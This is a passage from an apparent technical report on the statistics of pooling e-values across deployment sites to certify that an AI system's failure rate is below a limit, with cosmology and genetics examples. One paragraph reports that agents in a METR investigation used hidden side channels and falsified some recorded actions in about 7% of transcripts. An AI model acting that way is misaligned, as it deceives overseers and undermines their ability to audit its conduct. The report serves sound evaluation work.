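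Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured a similar effect in monitors for forecasting models. The monitor's null is that the error scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It multiplies together the evidence against this null and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In simulations with no real change, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Keeping only every 96th forecast restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms if the scores came from the true model. If the model was still learning, this reduced false alarms but did not guarantee a limit.

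The problem also appears in real data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this type on five public series, including electricity use, traffic and weather. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs without added corruption, whereas the 5% guarantee would allow about 7. On artificial exchangeable data, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Some of the real series may have changed over time, so some alarms may have been correct, but the guarantee did not apply to these series.

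### A rare trigger that every site shares

A stream can look regular and still be invalid for the claim an operator wants to make. Suppose a condition, such as a seasonal type of request, occurs in 1% of quarters and makes 10% of runs fail at every site, while no runs fail in other quarters. The average failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is exactly the limit.

A site that completes 1,000 runs in one quarter has a clean record 99% of the time. With the bet θ1 = 0, a clean record gives an e-value of 2.72, so the expected value is 2.69 when it should be at most 1. After 2,995 runs in one quarter, the site would pass the threshold 99% of the time. A more cautious bet doesn't solve this, since θ1 = 0.0005 still gives an expected value of 1.63 after 1,000 runs.

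No merging rule can fix these e-values, because every rule's guarantee requires each input to be valid on its own. Even averaging, which works under any dependence between valid e-values, returns 2.72 in 99% of quarters.

The calculation goes wrong because it tests a limit on the failure rate given the earlier runs, while the operator's claim is about the long-run average. At the start of a quarter, the first run has a 0.001 chance of failing. Each clean run makes it less likely that the trigger is present, and after 22 of them the next run has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The null that every run fails with probability at least 0.001 given the earlier runs is therefore false, and a large e-value is valid evidence against it. But the average rate, which includes the rare bad quarters, is still 0.001.

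A test of the average has to use periods long enough to include the trigger's effect. Let X be the share of all runs that fail in a quarter. If the expected value of X, given the earlier quarters, is at least 0.001, then (1 − X)/0.999 is a valid e-value for that quarter, and the operator can multiply these values over time. A clean quarter then adds no more evidence than a single clean run did before, however many sites took part. Reaching a combined e-value of 20 would take 2,995 clean quarters, or almost 750 years. If the operator somehow knew that the trigger always causes failures in 10% of runs, and each quarter had enough runs to reveal those failures, it would take 299 clean quarters, or about 75 years.

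An operator can avoid this wait by making a narrower claim, for example that the rate given the past was below 0.001 during at least some of the tested runs. Alternatively, engineers could look for possible triggers and test the system with each one present. That could provide evidence quickly, but only about the triggers they thought of.

### What records can reveal

| Source of dependence | What to check | What the check can miss |
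|---|---|---|
| Reused runs or prompts | Run identifiers, timestamps and prompt texts | Reworded prompts |
| Shared grader | Grader name and version at each site | Failures that the grader scored as passes |
| Identical weights | Checksums of the model files | Closely related models with different names |
| Common update or outage | Dates of updates and interrupted runs | Changes that a supplier did not announce |
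| Spreading attack | Similar inputs at several sites | Attacks that no site recognised |
| Communicating agents | Traffic between runs | Unknown channels and altered records |

METR's investigation shows how incomplete such records can be, even with the developer's cooperation. Agents used several channels besides the main message board, and most transcripts were missing some activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some recorded actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out missing subtler ones.

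Checking a grader takes a lot of work when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.002 and the grader misses half the failures. A person who rechecks 100 randomly chosen outputs that the grader passed has only about a 10% chance of finding a missed failure, and would need to check almost 3,000 for a 95% chance. Giving the grader known failures and counting how many it catches takes less work, but it only measures performance on familiar kinds of failure.

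Statistical tests for dependence are also an unreliable guide to whether a monitor will raise false alarms. In one of the simulations by Han and colleagues, a standard test for correlation over time rejected independence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised a false alarm in only 2. Han and Qu recommend running the deployed program on data for which the null is true and counting the alarms. For a safety claim, an operator could simulate logs with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and check that the e-value reaches 20 in no more than about 5% of them. This would expose overlapping scores or duplicated logs within the program, but not dependence that the simulation omits.

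Dependence between sites is hardest to detect when none of them has recorded a failure. If five sites each report 1,000 passes and no failures, the correlation between their results is undefined because the results don't vary. The sites might be independent, or they might share a failure trigger that has not yet occurred, and their records would look the same either way.

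## Averaging e-values when the dependence is unknown

An operator who can't tell whether five clean sites are independent can still merge their e-values by averaging them. Each site k gets a weight wk of zero or more. The operator fixes the weights before seeing any results, and they add up to at most 1. If every site fails at or above the limit, then

𝔼[w1E1 + … + w5E5] = w1𝔼[E1] + … + w5𝔼[E5] ≤ w1 + … + w5 ≤ 1.

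Expectation is linear, so the expected value of a weighted average is the weighted average of the expected values, even if one site's record completely determines the others. The weighted average of the e-values is therefore an e-value under arbitrary dependence, and the threshold of 20 still limits the probability of a false rejection to 5%.

Averaging gives the right answer when a developer, an auditor and a regulator each compute an e-value of 2.72 from the same 1,000 runs. The average is 2.72, which is the evidence those runs provide, whereas the product is 20.1.

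The weights need not be equal. Suppose one site plans 4,000 runs and four others plan 1,000 each, all with the bet θ1 = 0. If no run fails, the large site has an e-value of 54.7 and the others have 2.72 each. Equal weights give an average of 13.1, which is below the threshold. A weight of one half on the large site and one eighth on each of the others gives 28.7.

### Why no other rule does better

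It is natural to ask whether a more elaborate rule could get more out of the same e-values. Vovk and Wang first answered this for symmetric rules, which give the same result whatever the order of the streams. Take e-values of 100, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, whose average is 20.08, and suppose that a symmetric rule merges them into 25. Their proof constructs a set of valid e-values for which this rule fails:

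1. Assign the five values to the five sites in random order. Each site's e-value then has an expected value of 20.08.
2. Keep these values with probability 1/20.08, or about 5%, and otherwise set all five to 0. Each site's expected value falls to exactly 1, so all five are valid e-values.
3. Apply the rule. Because it is symmetric, it returns 25 whenever the values are kept, so its expected value is at least 25/20.08 = 1.245, and the rule is invalid.

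The same argument rules out any combined result above both the average and 1. It relies on the sites' e-values all dropping to 0 together. Independent sites would not do this, so the product can exceed the average when the sites are independent.

Other symmetric rules can beat the average only when it is below 1. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always returns 1 is valid, though useless. Vovk and Wang show that every valid symmetric rule gives at most λ + (1 − λ) × average, for some λ between 0 and 1. In betting terms, Skeptic keeps a share λ of the initial dollar and bets the rest. With λ = ½, five e-values of 0 merge to 0.5, but the average must reach 39 before the merged value reaches 20. Keeping this reserve is mainly useful if the merged value will later be multiplied by other e-values, because a merged value of 0 would make the whole product 0.

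Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extended the result to rules that treat streams differently. A rule is admissible if no other valid rule always gives at least as large a value and sometimes a larger one. Wang proved that the admissible rules are exactly the weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1. His proof finds the worst possible dependence using optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to match one distribution to another.

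A shorter proof by Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, starts at the point where all K e-values equal 1. Consider any list of outcomes, with probabilities, in which each stream averages exactly 1. Such a list describes valid e-values, so a valid rule's average result over it is at most 1. This means that the rule's graph, after one fills in all its dips, has a height of at most 1 at the starting point. A flat surface must then exist that has height 1 at that point and never lies below the graph. Its height is

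1 + w1(E1 − 1) + … + wK(EK − 1).

The rule never returns a negative number, so this surface cannot fall below zero. A negative weight would push it below zero when that stream's e-value was large enough, and weights adding up to more than 1 would put it below zero when every e-value is 0. The surface is therefore a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. Clerico's proof also covers rules in which a larger input can lower the result, and shows that these offer no improvement.

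The same conclusion holds for e-values that are updated as data arrive. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) proves that a rule merges arbitrary e-values if and only if it merges e-processes that share one record of past data, when applied at each moment to their current values. An operator can therefore monitor a weighted average in real time, and no other rule of this kind would improve on it.

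### What averaging costs

Averaging takes many more runs than multiplication when each site has only weak evidence. If every site has an e-value of 2.72, the average is 2.72, whether there are five sites or fifty. For sites with equal, clean records, the average reaches 20 only when each site's e-value does, which takes 2,995 runs per site with the bet θ1 = 0. The product of the e-values from five such sites reaches 20 with 599 runs per site, a fifth as many.

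The average of several e-values never exceeds the largest of them, and Wang shows that no merging rule valid under arbitrary dependence can exceed the larger of 1 and the largest input. If a rule could merge five e-values of 2.72 into a larger one, an operator could strengthen the evidence from one site by copying its log four times.

An equally weighted average is also never less than its largest input divided by the number of streams, so it can exceed the product when some e-values are small. The values 100, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average to 20.08 but multiply to 0.01. With the bet θ1 = 0.0001, a site reaches an e-value of 100 after 5,115 clean runs, and a site with two failures in 2,560 runs has an e-value of about 0.1. One site with strong evidence can therefore push the average over the threshold, but the rejection then shows only that at least one site is below the limit.

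The e-value that one site needs to bring the average up to the threshold by itself grows in proportion to the number of sites, but the number of runs it needs grows much more slowly. With the bet θ1 = 0, one site needs 4,603 clean runs to do this in a pool of five and 6,905 in a pool of fifty.

This makes the average more tolerant of failures as the runs accumulate. The next table uses five sites with the bet θ1 = 0 and a true failure rate of 0.0001. Its probabilities assume that the sites are independent, but the average is valid even if they aren't.

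| Runs per site | E-value of a clean site | Clean sites needed | Chance that the average is at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 20.0 | 5 of 5 | 22% |
| 3,218 | 25.0 | 4 of 5 | 58% |
| 3,505 | 33.3 | 3 of 5 | 84% |
| 3,911 | 50.0 | 2 of 5 | 96% |
| 4,603 | 100 | 1 of 5 | 99% |

If the operator could justify multiplying the e-values, the product with the bet θ1 = 0.0001 would have at least an 88% chance of reaching 20 within 1,177 runs per site. Averaging needs roughly three times as many runs for a similar chance, which is a substantial increase but smaller than the factor of five for sites with no failures.

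### Averaging within groups and multiplying across them

Operators often know something about which sites are related. Suppose that three of six sites share one grader and software supplier, the other three share a different grader and supplier, and nothing connects the two groups. The operator can average the e-values within each group and multiply the two averages. The product is a valid e-value whatever the dependence within each group.

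If all six sites report 2.72, each group averages 2.72 and the merged value is 7.40. Averaging all six would give 2.72, and multiplying all six would give about 405. If one site instead reports 0, its group's average falls to 1.81 and the merged value to 4.93, whereas multiplying all six would give 0.

Under this rule, the number of independent groups matters more than the number of sites. A third group with an average of 2.72 would raise the merged value to 20.1, but adding twenty more sites at 2.72 to an existing group would leave it unchanged. The groups must be independent of each other as wholes, or they must report in an order that makes each group's average a valid e-value given the earlier results. An operator who is unsure whether two groups share a source of failure can treat them as one group, which reduces power but keeps the result valid.

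*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) also multiplies e-values across independent studies and averages them across different analyses of the same data. It concerns studies that try to show that a difference is negligibly small.

Partial knowledge about dependence can also justify multiplying e-values. Wang notes that if the expected value of E1 × E2 under the null is at most some known number σ, then E1E2/σ is an e-value. For two sites with 1,000 runs each, a correlation of at most 0.2 between the e-values gives σ = 1.34. The merged e-value for two clean sites is then 7.40/1.34 = 5.5, about twice their average of 2.72. If the correlation could be as high as 1, σ is 2.72 and the merged e-value equals the average. The bound on the correlation would have to come from knowledge of how the sites operate.

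*Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) considers e-values that are independent within every group of m streams but may not be independent all together. The average of the products over all groups of m is then a valid e-value. In the earlier example of three e-values that were independent in pairs, the full product had an expected value of 2, while the average of the three pairwise products has an expected value of 1.

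Rules that contain products need such conditions even when averages do not. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for these product terms when observations are independent over time. If later observations depend on earlier ones, those conditions suffice only with a further argument about the expected values given the past. Weighted averages remain valid whether or not the observations are independent over time.

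### Overlapping releases from a dark-energy survey

Cosmologists face a similar problem with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures distances to galaxies and quasars. Some analyses of its data suggest that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, changes over time, whereas the standard cosmological model treats it as constant. DESI's second data release, DR2, contains the observations from the first, DR1, reprocessed together with new ones. Multiplying the evidence from both releases would therefore count the DR1 observations twice.

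In *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026) computed e-values for two data releases, DR1 and DR2. Each e-value is the mean, over 900 parameter settings, of the likelihood ratio of a changing-dark-energy model to the standard one. The e-value was 1.05 for DR1 and 33.97 for DR2. DR2 alone passes the threshold of 20, but the equal-weight average of the two releases, 17.51, does not.

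The outcome here depends on the weights, since any weight of 0.576 or more on DR2, with the rest on DR1, would have brought the average to at least 20. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fix the equal weights before DR2 came out. For the average that will include DR3, expected in 2027, they have now set weights of 1/9 on DR1, 3/9 on DR2 and 5/9 on DR3, in proportion to their roughly one, three and five years of observations.

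With these weights, the first two releases contribute 1.05/9 + 33.97/3 = 11.44, and an e-value of about 15 from DR3 would bring the total to 20. The total cannot fall as releases arrive. Under the null, its expected final value is at most 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Analysts can therefore check it after every release. The drawback is that the weight reserved for DR3 contributes nothing until DR3 arrives.

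A more exact method would count the DR1 observations once and add only the new information in DR2. To do this, an analyst has to know how measurement errors in the two releases are correlated. DESI has published the errors of each release but not these correlations. Outsiders cannot yet estimate them, because that requires running the same simulated surveys through both releases' processing.

Kim and colleagues tried several models of the relation and found that the result depended heavily on the model's structure.

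| Assumed relation between DR1 and DR2 | Combined e-value |
|---|---|
| None (equal-weight average) | 17.51 |
| None (average with the weights set for DR3) | 11.44 |
| The same fraction of DR1's errors persists in every redshift bin | at least 64.7 |
| Correlations that DESI used in its own consistency check | 28.9 to 33.7 |
| A separate fraction persists in each redshift bin | at least 16.2 |
| Any normally distributed errors that match the published figures | anywhere from 0 upwards |

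A redshift bin is a group of objects at similar distances. The last row shows why the exact method was uninformative without a model. Suppose that for one combination of measurements, DR1's errors almost determine DR2's. The new information in that combination then has almost no error, so even a tiny discrepancy from the standard model's prediction becomes overwhelming evidence against it. The combined e-value goes to 0 if the new information matches the prediction exactly, and can become arbitrarily large if it doesn't. Both cases are consistent with the published figures.

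The "at least" values are worst cases over a family of models. The smallest e-value over such a family is also an e-value if the family contains the true relation and the analyst does not narrow the family after seeing the data. But the worst case quickly becomes useless for broad families. It stays above 20 only if the correlation between the releases is below about 0.18 for every combination of measurements. In the model where a third of DR1's errors persist, the correlation reaches 0.71.

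An operator whose quarterly reports rescore all earlier runs has a similar problem, but can solve it more easily because run identifiers show which observations are new. DESI's reprocessing changes the old measurements themselves, so removing duplicates is not enough.

Averaging works for any dependence between releases, provided each release's e-value is valid. The DESI e-values depend on background quantities, such as the universe's matter density, which Kim and colleagues took from the Planck satellite. Across four sets of published Planck values, the DR2 e-value ranged from 8.70 to 1,417. Removing one of the seven redshift bins lowered it from 33.97 to 0.49. Switching between the averages in the table would change the result less than either of these.

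The DESI data also suggest that much of the lost power comes from the e-values themselves. In simulations of the standard model, the probability of a DR2 e-value as large as 33.97 was 0.000225, whereas Markov's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 0.0295. The Bonferroni correction doubles the simulated probability to 0.00045 to allow for two looks. This correction is also valid under any dependence between the releases and would clearly reject the standard model. The equal-weight average of the e-values guarantees only that the corresponding probability is at most 0.0571.

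The Bonferroni correction is an average of differently constructed e-values. Suppose each of two releases gets an e-value of 40 if its p-value is at most 0.025, and 0 otherwise. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 40 × 0.025 = 1 under the null, and their average reaches 20 whenever either p-value is at most 0.025. More generally, Wang points out that an analyst who knows the exact distribution of each e-value under the null can transform the e-values before averaging them. Kim and colleagues kept their original e-values because these measure evidence against a stated alternative and stay valid across releases under a rule fixed in advance. A transformation would do little to improve a failure-rate test of 2,995 runs with the bet θ1 = 0, since its e-value can only be 20 or 0.

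### Randomisation and exchangeability

An analyst who needs only a decision on whether to reject can improve the test further. Ramdas and Manole replace the fixed threshold of 20 with 20 × U, where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data. An average of A then leads to a rejection with probability A/20, or with certainty if A is 20 or more. Under the null, the expected value of A is at most 1, so the probability of a false rejection is still at most 5%. Five sites with e-values of 2.72 each would lead to a rejection 13.6% of the time, and DESI's average of 17.51 would do so 88% of the time.

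If sites report only whether their 5% tests rejected, the merged test rejects at random, with probability equal to the share of sites whose tests rejected. If three of five did, that probability is 60%. Wang shows that weighted averages of this kind are also the only admissible way to merge arbitrary tests at the same level.

Randomisation can also help when a test has to end early. The operator watches the e-value and rejects if it reaches 20. If the budget runs out first, the operator draws U once and compares the final e-value with 20 × U. A test that stops at 12 would then have a 60% chance of rejection instead of none.

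Because the test uses a random draw, two assessors with the same records could reach opposite conclusions. An operator could also keep drawing numbers until the system passes, which would invalidate the guarantee. A single public draw, announced beforehand, would prevent this, but a regulator may still be unwilling to approve a system partly by chance.

Ramdas and Manole's other test puts the streams in random order and rejects if the running average of their e-values ever reaches 20. Suppose one site has an e-value of 60 and four have 0.1. The overall average is 12.08, too low to reject. But if the large value comes first, second or third, the running average reaches 60, 30.05 or 20.07, so the test rejects with probability 60%. The test does no better than the overall average when every site has an e-value of 2.72, because every running average is then 2.72.

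No random draw is needed if the e-values are exchangeable. Exchangeability may be a reasonable assumption for sites that run the same test on similar traffic at the same time. It is harder to defend if the sites have different numbers of runs, or if the operator opened some of them in response to earlier results. Ramdas and Manole describe the gain as modest, since the inequality behind the test does not become stronger as more streams are added.

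Neither test contradicts the theorem about averages, which applies to rules that must return an e-value under every form of dependence. For exchangeable streams, Wang shows that the second test also gives an e-value, which is 20 if any running average reaches 20 and 0 otherwise. This e-value can be larger or smaller than a weighted average, depending on the data. Wang leaves open whether some other rule for exchangeable streams always does at least as well.

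## Which claim the pooled number supports: one site, most sites, every site or the average

The product and the average of the sites' e-values both test the global null, the hypothesis that every site's failure rate is at or above the limit. Rejecting it shows that at least one site is below the limit, but not which sites or how many.

Consider five sites that each make 4,000 runs and compute an e-value with the bet θ1 = 0.0001. Four sites have no failures and an e-value of 36.7 each. The fifth has five failures and an e-value of 0.000365. The product of the five e-values is about 660 and their average is 29.3, so both pass the threshold of 20, although the fifth site's observed failure rate of 0.00125 is above the limit. The average would still be 29.3 if all 4,000 runs at the fifth site had failed.

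A merged value would support a claim about all five sites if they were known to share one failure rate, because then either all of them are below the limit or none is. The records in the example are evidence against a shared rate, which operators may assume when every site runs the same model. If five sites have equal failure rates and equal numbers of runs, the chance that five independent failures all occur at the same site is 5 × (1/5)^5, or 0.16%.

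### Every site

The claim that every site is below the limit has a different null, the union null, which is that at least one site is at or above the limit. The smallest of the sites' e-values tests this null. If site 3 is at or above the limit, its e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The smallest e-value is never larger than site 3's, so its expected value is also at most 1. The same argument works for any other site, however the e-values depend on each other. In the example, the e-value for "every site" is 0.000365.

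*Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) gives the general principle that the evidence for a claim is the lowest e-value among all the possibilities the claim excludes. Ramdas and Wang describe this in betting terms, with Skeptic playing a separate game against each possibility and reporting the worst result.

A small e-value is not by itself evidence that a site is unsafe. A site exactly at the limit would have five or more failures in 4,000 runs about 37% of the time, and even a site at half the limit would about 5% of the time.

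The threshold for testing every site stays at 20 however many sites there are, but each site has to reach it from its own runs. The table assumes five independent sites, each with a true failure rate of 0.0001, and the bet θ1 = 0.0001.

| Runs per site | Failures a site can have and still reach 20 | Chance that all five sites are at 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3,327 | 0 | 19% |
| 5,885 | 1 | 53% |
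| 8,443 | 2 | 76% |
| 11,001 | 3 | 88% |

Rejecting the global null with the product of the e-values takes 1,177 runs per site. Supporting the claim about every site takes more than nine times as many runs per site for a similar chance of success.

Part of this loss arises because the guarantee is stricter than necessary in most cases. With the bet θ1 = 0 and 1,000 runs at each of five independent sites, all exactly at the limit, the smallest e-value is 2.72 if every site has a clean record and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.018, far below the permitted maximum of 1. The expected value comes close to 1 only when one site is at the limit and the others are almost certain to have large e-values. The test has to allow for that case because an operator can't rule it out.

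### At least r of K sites

These two claims are the extremes of a family of claims that at least r of the K sites are below the limit. Statisticians call the null of such a claim a partial conjunction hypothesis. It is the global null when r = 1 and the union null when r = K.

The rule for testing it follows from counting the unsafe sites. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) restates the null "fewer than r sites are below the limit" as "at least K − r + 1 sites are at or above it". For r = 3 and K = 5, at least three sites would be unsafe. The steps are then:

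1. If the analyst knew which three sites were unsafe, merging their e-values would give a valid e-value.
2. The analyst doesn't know, but the three smallest e-values, taken in order, are no larger than those of any other three sites.
3. A merging rule that treats all sites alike, and never falls when an input rises, therefore gives at most as much for the three smallest as for the three unsafe sites.

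The e-value for "at least r of K" comes from merging the K − r + 1 smallest e-values. *Catch me if you can* (2023) derives the version that merges by averaging, adapting a method that Benjamini and Heller proposed for p-values. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) describes their method as merging the K − r + 1 largest p-values, which are the weakest evidence.

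The next table applies the rule to the example. The last two columns require independent sites, while the average is valid under any dependence.

| Claim | Sites merged | Average | Product | Half the capital staked on each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | all 5 | 29.3 | 660 | about 63,000 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 4 smallest | 27.5 | 18.0 | 3,342 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 3 smallest | 24.4 | 0.49 | 177 |
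| At least 4 of 5 | 2 smallest | 18.3 | 0.013 | 9.4 |
| All 5 | smallest | 0.000365 | 0.000365 | 0.50 |

At the threshold of 20, the average supports the claim that at least three of the five sites are below the limit, while the product supports only the claim that at least one is. The product is larger when all five sites are included, but the fifth site's e-value stays in every row, and fewer clean sites remain to offset it. If only half the capital is staked at each site, one bad site can at worst halve the result. This rule also supports the claim of at least three sites, by a much wider margin than the average does. The best rule therefore depends on the claim, and the operator has to choose the rule before seeing the e-values.

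If the e-values are averaged, the operator doesn't have to choose r in advance. Let s be the true number of sites below the limit. Any false claim has r greater than s, so its e-value is the average of the smallest K − s e-values, or of fewer. This average cannot exceed the average over the K − s unsafe sites, which is a single valid e-value and reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The operator can therefore read down the column and report the strongest claim that passes.

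Ordinary p-values can do better if the number of runs was fixed beforehand. A site at the limit completes 4,000 clean runs with probability 0.0183, so each clean site has a p-value of 0.0183. The Bonferroni version of the Benjamini and Heller method multiplies the r-th smallest p-value by K − r + 1, and it too is valid under any dependence. For r = 4 this gives 2 × 0.0183 = 0.037, which supports the claim for four of five sites at the 5% level. But an operator who had chosen r = 3 would get 3 × 0.0183 = 0.055 and miss the 5% threshold, even though the claim is weaker. Reading down the column would also be unsafe here.

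Geneticists use partial conjunctions to check whether a link between a gene variant and a disease appears in several studies. Their studies often share participants, much as deployment sites may share test prompts. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 variants in two studies whose test statistics have a correlation of 0.7. A method that treats the studies as independent made six false discoveries, although it was meant to average at most one. The paper's own method, which converts the p-values to e-values, made none.

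Dey and colleagues also found that averaging the smallest e-values can be very conservative when most variants have no effect in any study. Their method first sets aside the least promising variants, which allows a less strict threshold for the rest. The same step could help an operator who tracks hundreds of kinds of failure at each site, but not one who tracks a single failure rate and so has nothing to set aside.

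### Naming the safe sites

The claim "at least three of five" doesn't identify which three. Listing the sites whose own e-values reach 20 isn't enough, because each extra site adds a chance of a false entry. If all five sites were exactly at the limit and independent, there would be about an 8.8% chance that at least one would complete 4,000 clean runs and so reach an e-value of 36.7.

Closed testing controls the family-wise error rate, here keeping the probability of declaring any unsafe site safe to at most 5%. The analyst computes an e-value for every group of sites, testing the null that all sites in the group are unsafe. This can be the average of the sites' e-values. A site's adjusted e-value is the smallest e-value of any group that contains it, and the analyst declares the site safe if this reaches 20. The guarantee holds because the sites that really are unsafe form one of these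 groups. No unsafe site's adjusted e-value can exceed that group's e-value, which has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

In the example, each clean site belongs to 16 groups. The eight groups without the fifth site all average 36.7. The others average 29.3, 27.5, 24.4 or 18.3, depending on how many clean sites they contain. The lowest average comes from pairing the clean site with the fifth site, so the adjusted value is 18.3 and the analyst can't name any site. With many sites, the number of groups becomes enormous, but Ramdas and Wang give a shortcut for the average that checks each site only together with the smallest e-values. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of sites.

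The data show that at least three of the five sites are below the limit, but not which ones. They leave open that any one of the four clean sites (1 to 4) is unsafe along with the fifth. They rule out that two clean sites are unsafe, because every group with two or more clean sites has an average e-value of at least 24.4. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* gives a procedure that bounds the number of errors in any list of sites, including one drawn up after seeing the results. Here, it shows that a list of the four clean sites contains at most one unsafe site.

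The shortfall is small when counted in runs. The next table shows how many clean runs a site needs before the analyst can name it, if every other site either has the same clean record or has failed so often that its e-value is close to zero.

| Other sites with an e-value near zero | E-value needed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,327 |
| 1 | 40 | 4,097 |
| 2 | 60 | 4,547 |
| 3 | 80 | 4,867 |
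| 4 | 100 | 5,115 |

In the example, 97 more clean runs at each of the four sites would be enough to name all four. They would also raise the e-value for "at least four of five" to 20.

An operator who cares most about one site can give it more weight in advance. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, extend closed testing to weighted averages, with weights that the analyst fixes beforehand for every group. If site 1 has a weight of 0.6 in each group that includes other sites, and those sites share the rest equally, its lowest value is 0.6 × 36.7 = 22.0, so the analyst can name that site. But the other sites then need stronger records in any group that includes site 1.

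An adjusted value of 18.3 can still be interpreted, even though it misses the threshold. Hartog and Lei prove that closed testing with e-values tolerates an error level chosen after the fact, which closed testing with p-values generally does not. Their guarantee limits the expected penalty for naming an unsafe site. The penalty is 1 divided by the error level the operator claims, so it is 20 at 5% and 10 at 10%, and it is zero if no unsafe site is named. Its expected value is at most 1 however the operator picks the level. The operator in the example could name all four clean sites at a level of 1/18.3, or 5.5%. This is weaker than a guarantee made in advance that the probability of error is at most 5.5%, because the level depends on the data.

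They also warn that e-values can lose a lot of power against the best p-values when the sample size is fixed and the model is simple, as the example shows. Simes' test rejects a group's null if, for some i, the i-th smallest of its n p-values is at most 0.05 × i/n. For a clean site paired with the fifth, the smaller p-value of 0.0183 is below 0.025, so the test rejects the pair's null. It also rejects the nulls for the larger groups. Closed testing with Simes' test would therefore reject the null for each of the four clean sites after 4,000 runs. Unlike averaging e-values, it requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance and the sites to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

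A list with a looser guarantee may be good enough for some purposes. One such guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of named sites that are unsafe, counting the share as zero if the list is empty. The e-BH procedure, which Ramdas and Wang treat at length, keeps this rate to at most 5%. It finds the largest R for which at least R sites have e-values of at least 20 × K/R, then names those R sites. A list of four requires e-values of at least 25, so e-BH names all four clean sites. The proof again relies only on expected values. Each unsafe site on the list adds 1/R to the share, and the threshold makes 1/R at most that site's e-value divided by 20K. Summing over the unsafe sites gives an expected share of at most 1/20, however the e-values depend on one another.

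With so few sites, the looser guarantee could hide a risk. If a programme always named four sites as safe, a false discovery rate of 5% would permit one of them to be unsafe in 20% of cases. The false discovery rate is better suited to long lists. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) gives the example of a journal that asks for an e-value with each submitted study, merges the e-values for the same hypothesis, and controls the false discovery rate across everything it publishes.

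Sites may also open one after another, so the full list is not known at the start. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) studies this setting and shows that if a procedure for bounding the share of true discoveries cannot be improved, it must be based on e-values.

### The average rate

An operator may care less about individual sites than about how often the system fails overall, which is a different claim. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) draws the same distinction for two weather forecasters. Its strong null is that the first is no better than the second on any day, and its weak null is that the first is no better on average. If the first forecaster is better on a few days but worse overall, evidence against the strong null can grow without limit while the weak null remains true. The global null corresponds to the strong null because it concerns every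 site, so evidence against it is not necessarily evidence about the average.

We can't judge the average failure rate from the average of the e-values. If four of five equal sites never fail and the fifth fails at a rate of 0.005, the average rate is exactly 0.001. Yet after 4,000 runs per site, the average of the e-values is certain to be at least 29.3.

The product does test the average rate under some conditions. The runs have to be independent, every site has to use the same fixed bet, and the number of runs at each site has to be set in advance. Let site k have nk runs and a failure rate θk, and write c for (θ0 − θ1)/[θ0(1 − θ0)]. One run at site k multiplies the e-value on average by 1 − c(θk − θ0), as in the first section of the report, so the expected value of the product is

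[1 − c(θ1st − θ0)]^n1st × … × [1 − c(θKth − θ0)]^nKth,

where the labels 1st to Kth mark the sites. This is a product of n positive numbers, one for each run. By the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, such a product is at most the average of the numbers raised to the power n. The expected value is therefore at most

[1 − c(θ̄ − θ0)]^n,

where θ̄ is the failure rate averaged over all n runs. If θ̄ is at or above the limit, the bracket is at most 1, and the product is a valid e-value for the null that the run-weighted average rate is too high. With four perfect sites and one at 0.005, the expected product after 4,000 runs each is 0.97.

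If the conditions hold, the product of 660 in the example is therefore strong evidence that the average rate over the 20,000 runs is below 0.001. The observed rate is 5 in 20,000, or 0.00025. But an average just below the limit is compatible with one of five equal sites failing at almost five times the limit, so the product gives anyone who depends on a single site little evidence that its rate is below the limit.

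The product of the sites' e-values tests the average failure rate only if every site makes the same bet. If one site bets on θ1 = 0.0001 and another on θ1 = 0.001, which is the limit itself, the second site's e-value stays at 1 whatever happens there. If the first site never fails and the second fails at a rate of 0.002, the average rate over equal numbers of runs is at the limit, yet the product is certain to reach 20 after 3,327 runs at each site.

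The result concerns an average that weights each site by its number of test runs, which may differ from an average over users. If the fifth site in the example served 90% of the users, the observed rates would imply a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.00125 ≈ 0.0011 per use, above the limit. To support a claim about users, an operator should assign test runs to sites in proportion to expected traffic.

The average becomes misleading when the operator moves traffic towards the safer site during the test. Suppose site A never fails, site B fails at a rate of 0.002, and each gets half the traffic, so that the average rate is exactly at the limit. After 2,000 runs at each site, B has had the expected four failures and the product is 0.0037. If the operator then sends all traffic to A, the product reaches 20 after another 9,559 runs without a failure. It was certain to reach 20 eventually because A never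 fails, even though neither site has become safer.

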